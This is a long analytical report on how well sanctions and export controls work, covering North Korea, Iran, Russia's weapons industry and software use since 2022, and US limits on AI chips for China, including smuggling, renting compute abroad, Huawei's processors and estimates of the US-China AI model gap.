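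The sanctions still did economic damage. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by 3.5% in 2017 and 4.1% in 2018. Millar and colleagues report modest growth in North Korea, but the World Bank figures they cite are for South Korea. The economic decline did not lead to fewer bombs, because the government protected its weapons programmes and left ordinary people to bear much of the hardship.

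### The end of the UN expert panel

From 2009, a panel of experts investigated violations of the North Korea sanctions for the Security Council. It examined seized cargo, traced companies and published its findings. Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate in March 2024, and the panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions remained in force, but the UN no longer had a specialist team investigating violations.

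That October, eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea, Japan and several European states, created a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. The estimates of workers' earnings come from this team, which shows that its members can still collect detailed evidence, and they can publish it without Russian or Chinese consent. But the team has no UN mandate, and China and Russia, where most of the workers live, are not members. They can dismiss its findings more easily than those of the panel it replaced, which included their own experts.

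The team wants the Security Council to restore the old panel. The United States agrees, while China and Russia want to ease the sanctions. Even a restored panel could only report violations, and governments would still have to decide whether to act. When a UN panel assessed the sanctions on Iran in 2012, about 60% of member states had not filed the required reports on how they were applying the latest measures.

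### When a government doubts that sanctions will end

Sanctions meant to change a government's behaviour have to offer it something for complying. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller argues that a government must believe both that seeking the bomb will bring severe US sanctions and that it can avoid or end them by holding back.

Suppose sanctions do a government 10 units of harm a year and it values its nuclear programme at 6. If it thinks giving up the programme brings a 90% chance of relief, it can expect to gain 9 units, so it should comply. If it puts the chance at 50%, it can expect only 5 and should refuse. The countries imposing the sanctions could make up for that doubt by doubling them. But if the government puts the chance of relief at only 10%, the sanctions would have to do more than 60 units of harm a year to make complying worthwhile.

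Miller thinks the United States has given governments good reason to doubt its promises. It abandoned the Agreed Framework with North Korea after delaying many of the promised benefits. In 2011 it backed the air campaign that overthrew Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, eight years after he had given up his weapons programmes. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their weapons. The United States later withdrew from the 2015 agreement with Iran, although Iran was complying.

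Lifting sanctions may also deliver less than the target expects. Iran did not get the economic benefits it had expected from the 2015 agreement, as Davenport (2025) notes in a review of the book *Sanctions for Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*. Foreign banks and companies can stay away because they fear sanctions will return. Two contributors to the book, David Cortright and Thomas Biersteker, suggest adding investment guarantees, which would give companies some protection if a deal collapsed.

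Iran's recent behaviour partly supports Miller's argument. Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* says Iran's supreme leader was wary of negotiating in 2025 because of the American withdrawal. Iran and the United States nevertheless held five rounds of talks, and the first Israeli strikes came two days before the sixth. In November 2026 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked what an agreement would be worth if someone violated it two months later and the war resumed (Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*). He said fighting had resumed 15 days after the June memorandum.

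A government that wants to keep its nuclear programme also has reason to exaggerate its distrust. Iran kept negotiating after 2018, so it must have thought some sanctions relief was possible. The United States and its allies have reason for distrust too, because Iran built its enrichment plant at Fordow in secret and North Korea hid its work on centrifuges. They may therefore withhold relief until they have proof of compliance, while the other side wants relief before it gives up its main source of leverage.

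A target's doubt that controls will be lifted matters less when the government imposing them only wants to hold a rival back. An American ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, for instance, can limit China's supply even if Chinese leaders never expect the ban to end. But companies and officials have more reason to spend heavily on substitutes if they think a ban is permanent, as North Korea did when it learned to make its own machine tools.

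## Russia's weapons industry and software users since 2022

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia lost normal access to Western hardware and software at about the same time, so it is a good case for comparing the two. The United States and its allies restricted exports of chips and machine tools, and most large Western software companies stopped serving Russian customers. The hardware controls reduced Russia's imports of these goods and raised their price, but its output of missiles and drones still grew several times over. Much of the software is still in use because installed copies kept working, but updates, support and online services became harder to get.

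### The common list of battlefield goods

Russian weapons contain many cheap electronic parts that export control officials had long considered harmless. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Britain therefore drew up a shared list of the goods Russia most needs for its weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Common High Priority List* identifies them by 50 customs codes. The codes are so broad that one covers processors and controllers of every kind, whether they are used in washing machines or missiles.

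The KSE Institute in Kyiv tracks Russia's imports of these goods. Its *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) covers suppliers and routes, and a second edition (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) adds prices.

| Tier | Goods | Russia's imports since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits (chips) | Lasting shortfall, with Hong Kong now the main source |
| 2 | Wireless, satellite navigation and passive components | More network equipment goes to Russia's neighbours, possibly for resale |
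| 3.A | Other electronic components, navigation equipment, cameras | China replaced nearly all Western power converters, but sells Russia fewer radar and display parts than before |
| 3.B | Bearings and optical parts | Probably little decline, thanks to Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand |
| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing electronics | Still available, at a significant mark-up |
| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools | Higher than before the war, but at several times the normal Chinese price |

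Chips were the hardest imports to replace. In 2021 Russia bought about $20 million worth a month from the Netherlands, rising to $63 million in December, apparently to build up a stock before the invasion. Supplies from Hong Kong have not replaced even the Dutch shipments, and some are probably Western chips resold at a mark-up.

The machine tool figures are in money, so they don't show how precise the machines are. Before the war, Russia bought most of these machines from the countries that make the best ones. *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025), by the British defence institute RUSI, found that Russian air defence plants still rely on Western measuring equipment, and on Western machine tools when they repair war damage.

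### How far imports fell

Risinger and Hilgenstock of the KSE Institute estimate that the value of Russia's imports of listed goods fell by more than half for an extended period. But the institute's earlier report, *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (January 2024), put imports in the first ten months of 2023 at $8.77 billion, only 10% below the pre-sanctions level. Bruegel (2024), a Brussels research institute, also found that imports had nearly recovered.

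Differences in the data probably explain much of the difference between the estimates. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, and unofficial copies of its customs records became less complete after 2023. The newer estimates therefore rely on what other countries report selling to Russia. The United Arab Emirates does not report sales in this much detail, and governments under American pressure have reason to hide them. Risinger and colleagues state that their method undercounts evasion.

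Imports probably fell after 2023, though by an uncertain amount. The Insider's *Tightening loopholes* found from customs data that Russia's imports of restricted industrial goods dropped from $11 billion in 2023 to $7.7 billion in 2024. The outlet's later *Covering their trail* reported that the 2025 records left out 180 categories of high-tech goods, apparently to protect suppliers from sanctions.

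Prices are further evidence that the controls had an effect. According to The Moscow Times (2025), a Bank of Finland study found that Chinese prices for controlled goods rose by 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, and by 9% for other buyers of similar goods. Russia was paying about 70% more than it would have if its prices had risen at the same rate as other buyers' prices. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* adds that Russia spent 76% more on Chinese ball bearings but got 13% fewer, so the price per bearing roughly doubled. For Turkish goods, the extra increase for Russian buyers was 25 to 55%.

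Risinger and Hilgenstock calculate a much higher Chinese mark-up of about 300% in 2025, or four times what China's other customers paid. But Russia was already paying more than others in 2021, perhaps because it bought better versions, so the Finnish figure is a better guide to the effect of the controls. Across all its suppliers, Russia paid less than 50% above world prices for most of the war.

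### Hong Kong, Turkey and Central Asia

Western parts usually reach Russia through distributors. A manufacturer sells chips to a wholesaler, which sells them to a trading company in a country without controls, which sells them to a Russian importer. Albeu's *Investigation into Russian drones*, summarising work by the Kyiv Independent, describes three or four such stages. CyNews' *Made in the EU, Dropped on Kyiv* reports that journalists found 672 shipments of restricted parts from European manufacturers in fifteen months. The shipments came from 178 companies, mostly in China and Hong Kong, and nothing indicated that the manufacturers had broken the law.

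Bruegel also named Turkey and the United Arab Emirates as routes, and pointed to huge increases in Western exports to Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Risinger and Hilgenstock, however, found little evidence of large-scale diversion through Russia's customs union, which includes Kazakhstan, apart from a few goods such as network equipment.

Supply routes to Russia can open and close quickly, as India's sales show. In 2023 India sold Russia between $1 million and $10 million of tier 3.A electronics in an average month. Sales reached $137 million in August 2024 and fell to $7 million in September. The United States had gained the power in December 2023 to punish foreign banks that handled payments for such goods, and an American official reportedly warned Indian banks in July 2024. Threatening banks could stop a whole trade, whereas Russia often responded to sanctions on one trading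 company by using another. According to Defense News' *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles* (2026), Russia can replace these companies almost as fast as governments sanction them.

### Western parts in recovered weapons

*Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025) presents the findings of Conflict Armament Research, a British group that takes apart weapons recovered in Ukraine. In a sample of 3,211 parts, about 36% of those from Russian missiles were Russian, compared with 7% of those from Russian drones. Investigators also identified the makers of more than 1,400 parts from twenty Iranian Shahed-type drones, and all but 15 of those parts were foreign.

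A third of the parts from Russian missiles and drones carried American brands. Many American firms have their chips made abroad, and some of the parts were counterfeit, so an American brand does not show that a part came from the United States. Investigators can examine only the weapons that Ukraine recovers in reasonable condition.

Russia has replaced some foreign parts with its own. In a Kh-69 cruise missile recovered in August 2024, 29% of the parts made in 2021 were Russian, compared with 90% of those made in 2023 and 94% of those made in 2024. This is only one missile, and many of its Russian parts were simple, such as transistors and voltage converters. Processors seem to be harder to replace. Interfax-Ukraine's *Presidential commissioner* reports that Russia replaced American processors in its Kinzhal missile with its own in 2023, but that a Kinzhal shot down in May 2026 had American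 ones again. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, who runs Ukraine's sanctions policy, concluded that the Russian versions had failed. Another possibility is that Russia found it easy to buy American processors again.

New parts still reach Russia's weapons makers quickly. A drone shot down near Kyiv in August 2026 contained seven parts made that year. But weapons can also use old electronics, and one missile circuit board had a processor marked 1986. Old chips, however, are too slow and use too much power for frontier AI.

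### Missile and drone output from 2022 to 2026

| Weapon | 2022–2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kh-101 cruise missile | 5 a month, then 35 | — | 60–70 a month | More than 80 a month |
| Iskander-M ballistic missile | — | 40 a month | 60–70 a month | Up to 65 a month |
| Kinzhal air-launched missile | — | 4–5 a month | 10–15 a month | Suspended |
| Shahed-type attack drones | — | At least 590 a month | 2,700 a month | About 6,000 a month |

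Most of these estimates come from Ukrainian military intelligence, as reported in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia’s ballistic missile production up at least 66% over past year*, Diakonov's *Russia ramps up Shahed drone production to 2,700 per month* (2025) and UNN's *DIU* (2026). Hayes cites the 2024 drone estimate, which covers one factory. The Kh-101 figures for 2022 and 2023 are the weakest because they come from *Ukrainan konflikti/sota*, a Finnish forum thread summarising a research report.

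Ukraine has reason to stress high Russian output because it wants more interceptors and tighter sanctions. But the Iskander figure has some independent support. According to Defence Industry Europe's *How many cruise and ballistic missiles can Russia’s defence industry produce?*, Russian defence ministry plans called for 750 Iskander ballistic missiles in 2025, or about 62 a month.

The Kinzhal is the only weapon in the table that Russia stopped making, and sanctions were probably not the main reason. Glavcom (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports that the missile was expensive and often missed by 30 metres or more. A source in the Ukrainian president's office told the site that sanctions had also made parts harder to get. Russia moved the production capacity to other missiles.

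Output could rise while imports fell, partly because missiles need few parts. An Iskander recovered in July 2026 contained 147 foreign parts, so 65 missiles a month would need fewer than 10,000, most of them tiny. Drones need far more. The Irish Times (2026) reports that a Geran-2, the Russian version of the Shahed, contains about 300 foreign parts, so the current rate of 2,000 drones a month requires roughly 600,000. Even that is a small flow for the electronics trade, and the Russian government can put weapons ahead of civilian industry.

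The controls may still have limited how much Russia could make. *Crafting the Russian War Economy* (2024), by the American defence research organisation CNA, describes how arms makers had to find Russian substitutes, import goods without the manufacturers' consent or turn to friendly governments. All three take time and money. RUSI found in late 2025 that Russia was firing air defence missiles faster than it could make them. Nobody has a good estimate of what Russia would have produced without the embargo.

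### The loss of Western software services

Before the war, SAP, Oracle and Microsoft had about 60% of the Russian market for software for managing company accounts, stock and orders, according to *Почему крупный бизнес держится за SAP и какой должна быть российская ERP* (2026), from the Russian technology news site CNews. In 2022 all three withdrew from Russia or began to, as did Autodesk, Siemens and other makers of engineering software. Many customers could no longer buy or renew licences or get support from the makers.

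Russian users kept the programs already on their computers. An installed program runs without its maker unless it has to check its licence online. An update is a new file, so the maker can withhold it, though someone may copy it from a customer elsewhere. Support depends on the maker's staff. A cloud service runs on the provider's machines, so the provider can shut out a customer at once. The backup software firm Veeam suspended its Russian business in 2022 and blocked Russian customers' accounts in 2024. CNews reported in May 2026 that about 30% of Russian companies still used Veeam's products without support.

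In September 2024, the United States made much of this withdrawal a legal requirement. Cleary Trade Watch's *U.S., UK and EU Sanctions Alignment* (2024) describes two measures. From 12 September, Americans could not provide Russia with IT consultancy and design services, or with support and cloud services for business management, design and manufacturing software. Four days later, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export such software to Russia and Belarus, although it was ordinary commercial software not on the control list. Kelley Drye's *United States Expands Sanctions and Export Controls on Russia* lists twelve types of software, including computer-aided design, and notes that updates also require a licence. The rules came more than two years after the main companies began to leave, and they could not remove copies already in Russia.

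### What Russian software users did

Many companies kept their old programs. By 2026, VMware, which lets one server do the work of several, was still used on about 40% of Russia's corporate servers, down from 80% before 2022. According to CNews, a survey of only about 80 managers by Naumen, a Russian software maker, found that over 70% of companies still used foreign business software and 12% said they were waiting for foreign suppliers to return.

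Engineers often turned to unlicensed copies. Vedomosti (2026) reported a Russian developer's estimate that pirated foreign programs made up 70% of the design software market at the start of 2026. These copies do not appear in purchase records. CNews' *ИТ-импортозамещение разгонит рынок инженерного ПО с 65 до 119 миллиардов* (2026) reports that Russian design programs made up 90% of official purchases by the end of 2023 but only 15 to 20% of the licences in use. Some builders bought Russian software to satisfy regulators and rarely opened it.

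Other companies kept buying from abroad. Grey imports of Western components to keep old systems running cost 30 to 100% more than normal. CNews reported that Russian companies spent nearly 75 billion roubles on foreign IT services in the second quarter of 2026, almost a third more than in the previous quarter, though the suppliers were not necessarily Western.

Russian products did best where the work was easiest to transfer. CNews' *Вместо SAP. Кто и как переходит на российские ERP взамен импортных* (2026) gives the share of organisations still using each type of foreign software.

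| Type of software | Still using foreign products |
|---|---|
| Document management | 13% |
| Information security | 17% |
| Business management, such as SAP | 35% |
| Engineering design and manufacturing | 44% |
| Product data management | 59% |

Large companies have been slow to give up SAP. CNews attributes this to the lack of a mature alternative, the high cost of switching and the fear of interrupting work that depends on it. The oil company Gazprom Neft began introducing programs from the Russian firm 1C in 2019, before the invasion. It now uses them at 34 of its businesses, ten of which switched from SAP, according to CNews. Russian Railways now uses 22 systems for personnel work that it once did with SAP alone, although the new systems can also do more.

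### The cost in quality and security

Nearly a third of the companies in Naumen's survey said they had found no Russian program that could fully replace their foreign one, and 16% said Russian software was too expensive. CNews' *У российского ПО для станкостроения нашлось 16 «белых пятен»* (2026) reports 16 areas of machine-tool software in which Russian products are missing or far behind. Consultants quoted in CNews' *Только 15% компаний в российской промышленности используют отечественные системы автоматизированного проектирования* (2026) expected Russian products to need another three to seven years to match foreign ones in the hardest fields, such as chip design and engineering simulation.

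Running old copies also leaves known flaws unpatched. One flaw in Exchange, Microsoft's email server, affected about 77,000 Russian servers. In 2023 Exchange accounted for half of the investigated attacks on publicly accessible Russian applications. Much of this evidence comes from firms and organisations that sell or promote Russian software, so they have reason to stress the risks of foreign programs and the number of customers still to win. Their admission that their own products are often not good enough is more convincing, because it goes against their interests.

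The United States also briefly withheld design software from Chinese chip makers in 2025. Installed programs are like downloaded model weights, and cloud services are like closed AI models. But design software loses value more slowly than an AI model, since an engineer can still design a good part with a program from 2021.

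## Limits on AI chips for China

Many people who doubt that governments can control AI software favor controlling the chips it runs on instead, because chips must be made in factories and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes most of them using machines that only ASML of the Netherlands builds, and three companies supply nearly all the fast memory the chips need. Frontier AI developers also use tens of thousands of chips or more, in buildings that satellites can photograph.

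The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies have obtained many anyway, but still have much less computing power than their American rivals. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. Even so, China's best models have usually trailed the American ones by less than a year, and it is hard to say how much of that gap the controls caused.

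### What the limits measure

The first rules restricted both China's ability to buy advanced chips and its ability to make them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). To separate data-centre chips from those in ordinary computers, officials use a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers involved

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,832. It can perform half as many on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

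Under the October 2022 rules, a chip needed an export licence if it both had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results. Nvidia avoided the licence requirement by slowing the links on its A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the slower versions to China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

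| Date | Change in US rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on TPP and link speed | Nvidia designs the A800 and H800 for China |
| October 2023 | Link speed dropped, limit on TPP per unit of chip area added | A800 and H800 need licences, and Nvidia designs the H20 |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | Chinese chip makers lose their legal supply of foreign memory |
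| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Sales stop until July |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips up to the level of the H200 | Large sales become possible |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips in other countries | Data centres abroad need licences for large Chinese customers |

The H20 had a TPP of 2,368, 15% of the H100's. But it could read its memory slightly faster than an H100, and a model has to read its weights from memory repeatedly as it produces text. The H20 was therefore poor for training models but good for running them, a difference that TPP does not reflect.

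Chinese companies bought nearly $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Their combined computing speed equaled that of about 220,000 H100s, so the buyers paid roughly $82,000 for the equivalent of one H100. In the cases Epoch examined, an H100 cost about $25,000. This comparison slightly understates the H20's value because it leaves out memory, but it suggests that the limits made training much more expensive.

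The US government changed its position on exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China twice in 2025. The National Law Review notes that Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge after the April licence requirement. Sales resumed three months later. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to getting China to resume exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for powerful magnets. China then restricted H20 imports.

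The January 2026 rule went further and allowed sales of the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory. The conditions included a 25% tariff, independent testing and a 50% cap on volume (Introl, *BIS Export Policy Shift*, 2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power that China could manufacture that year (IFP, 2026). But in the spring, regulatory uncertainty was still holding up shipments, and the Chinese government was pushing companies towards domestic chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

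### Stockpiles and smuggling

Each new limit gave Chinese companies a reason to buy the chips that were still legal. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips because they feared the rules would soon tighten, which happened two months later. A stockpile of chips loses value faster than a stockpile of machine tools, because newer chips do far more work for the same electricity, but it can supply a developer for several years.

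Smuggling grew as legal sales shrank. Epoch estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. It gives a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

Epoch reached this number in two ways. For the first, it added up cases from indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch assumed about a quarter, partly from evidence on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

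Two cases make up about 90% of the known diversions. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them to China. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Some of the missing chips may never have reached China, and most of the allegations were unproven when Epoch made its estimate.

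Other evidence points to a large trade. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling, though trade records can differ for other reasons.

Chips are easier to count than files, but the United States evidently lost track of a great many. Even so, smuggling has not given China anything like equal access to them. Epoch's figures imply that Colossus 2, a single American data centre owned by SpaceX, now has about 75% more computing power than all the chips smuggled into China through 2025, based on Epoch's central estimate.

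### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use banned chips without importing them. They rented time on processors in other countries, sent their data there and downloaded the finished models. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as a result. Renters sometimes worked through intermediaries. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia, on Alibaba's behalf, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

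It was unclear whether this was legal. Since October 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" based in China, but the rule did not specify whether this included chips rented to such an entity. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that officials had previously said that providing computing capacity was not an export.

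ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of the country's AI computing power. One analyst counted chips, including smuggled ones and those rented abroad, and estimated that China had the equivalent of about 2.7 million H100s. A second analyst, who had not seen that figure, estimated how much compute Chinese AI services needed and arrived at 2.8 million. The second analyst warned that both estimates could be wrong.

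### The November 2026 rule

A rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires exporters to get a licence if they know their chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or about twenty other places. That is the capacity of 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At 40% of their top speed, 758 H100s would take more than two years to perform the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations that outside researchers think OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its frontier model of 2023.

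The rule requires chip sellers to be able to show how a data centre screens its clients and their ultimate owners. If the data centre refuses to answer, the seller must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can apply to chips already installed if their use changes. Data centres that were already serving large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA (2026).

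To curb smuggling, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company. And it makes it harder for Chinese designers to have AI chips made at foreign factories.

The rule still has gaps. Its limit applies to each data centre or group of linked ones, so a Chinese company might rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers. That would be enough to run many copies of a finished model, but would make it hard to train a very large one. The rule also doesn't cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. It may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill giving it power over remote access, which suggests that the agency doubted it already had that power.

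Still, the rule seems to have affected the market quickly. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7% between the end of October and late November. People familiar with Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, told Reuters that the company usually takes six months between major releases but expects to take twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

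If Moonshot releases a model every six months, its newest one is three months old on average. If it releases one every twelve months, the average rises to six months, so the company would fall another three months behind even if each new model were as good relative to its rivals as before. The slowdown to twelve months is a forecast from unnamed sources that assumes a complete loss of access, and the government could still grant licences. A rival, Z.ai, has already delayed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, though partly because American companies have got better at preventing distillation.

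### Huawei's processors

Chinese developers that lose access to Nvidia will mostly turn to Huawei, whose Ascend processors are the leading domestic alternative. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* cites figures from the market research firm IDC showing that Chinese companies sold 1.65 million AI processors in China in 2025, about half of them Huawei's, while Nvidia sold 2.2 million. Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026.

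These figures exaggerate how much of Nvidia's supply China has replaced, because they give weak and powerful chips equal weight. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and to remain three to four years behind in performance per chip until at least 2030.

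Memory is the main bottleneck. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked beside the processor so that data can reach it very quickly. The United States restricted exports of this memory in December 2024. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (Squire Patton Boggs, 2024) says the rules were meant to delay China's AI development. Epoch thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese memory.

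Huawei can partly compensate for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), but that is 7% of Colossus 2's. Using more, weaker chips also takes more electricity and makes breakdowns more frequent during a long training run.

The evidence on training with Chinese chips is mixed. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei's processors delayed one of DeepSeek's models. But the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese processors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows China's technology industry, told VOA that 2027 would be a critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western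 performance.

### MATLAB and chip-design software

The United States has also tried withholding ordinary technical software from China. In 2020 it put Harbin Institute of Technology and Harbin Engineering University on its trade blacklist because of their military research. MathWorks, an American company, then cancelled their licences for MATLAB, a program engineers use for calculations and designing control systems.

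MathWorks could cut off the universities' access to MATLAB because they rented it on licences that the company had to keep renewing. But researchers could do much of the same work with free software such as Python or GNU Octave, which runs many MATLAB programs unchanged. MATLAB's specialised add-ons were harder to replace, and years of teaching material and old code depended on them. In 2022 a Chinese team with ties to Peking University released a competing program called Baltamatica. The ban was a nuisance, but it probably did not prevent the universities from doing any calculation they needed.

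Chip-design software is much harder to replace. A modern processor contains billions of transistors, and engineers need software to lay them out, check the connections and simulate the result before paying a factory to make it. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, had more than 70% of the Chinese market when the United States told them in late May 2025 to stop supplying China without a licence. The United States lifted the order in early July, as part of a trade truce in which China agreed to ease its limits on rare earths.

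The order lasted less than six weeks, which was too short to show what a lasting ban would do. As in Russia, engineers could keep using many installed programs, but they could not count on getting the files that describe the latest manufacturing processes. Synopsys later said the restrictions had disrupted new chip designs in China. The order's quick end shows that a country can resist a control by withholding something in return. Neither the Soviet Union nor India could do this on the same scale when the United States denied them computers.

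### How far behind Chinese models are

The most detailed public measurements of the gap come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of problems in cybersecurity, programming, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then used a method from educational testing to estimate each model's ability, θ, and each problem's difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a problem is

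p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a problem by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds on any problem. It should solve about 93% of the problems that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

To express this difference in months, CAISI looked for the American model closest in ability to DeepSeek's. It was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests, its model matched American ones that were only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that were not public, which are harder for a developer to prepare for. On a private programming test, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, but in a mathematics competition they were almost equal, at 97% and 100%.

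In July 2026 CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Other evaluators use different tests and comparisons. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and tracks the best model from each country. The UK's AI Security Institute compared Chinese open-weight models with closed ones, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Stanford University's AI Index, summarised in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), compared models' scores instead of their release dates.

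| Evaluator | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Stanford AI Index | Published April 2026 | 2.7% in performance |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |

A few percentage points can represent months of progress, especially on tests where the best models already score close to the maximum, so the Stanford figure may be closer to the others than it looks.

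The gap also depends on when someone measures it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked third in the world on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up (reported in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). But British and American government testers found it well below the newest frontier models in cybersecurity (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). By September, K3 had fallen to ninth (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) put the potential gap at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

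Evaluators disagree about the trend as well. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI's results show the gap widening, while Artificial Analysis's show it holding fairly steady. The British figures show it narrowing. All of them cover only released models, so they miss any stronger systems that developers in either country haven't released.

### Whether the controls slowed China

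Supporters of the chip controls credit them with keeping China behind. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *China’s AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the restrictions should stay. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian identifies advanced chips and memory as the main constraint on China's computing power, one that its plentiful electricity cannot overcome.

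This view assumes that without the controls, Chinese companies would have bought many more chips and built better models with them. IFP estimated that if Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a proposed chip more than twelve times as powerful as the H20, Chinese developers could have supercomputers as powerful as American ones at similar cost. But they would still have had to pay for the chips, and Epoch found that China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Chinese developers were also behind before the controls could have had much effect, so some of the gap would probably exist anyway.

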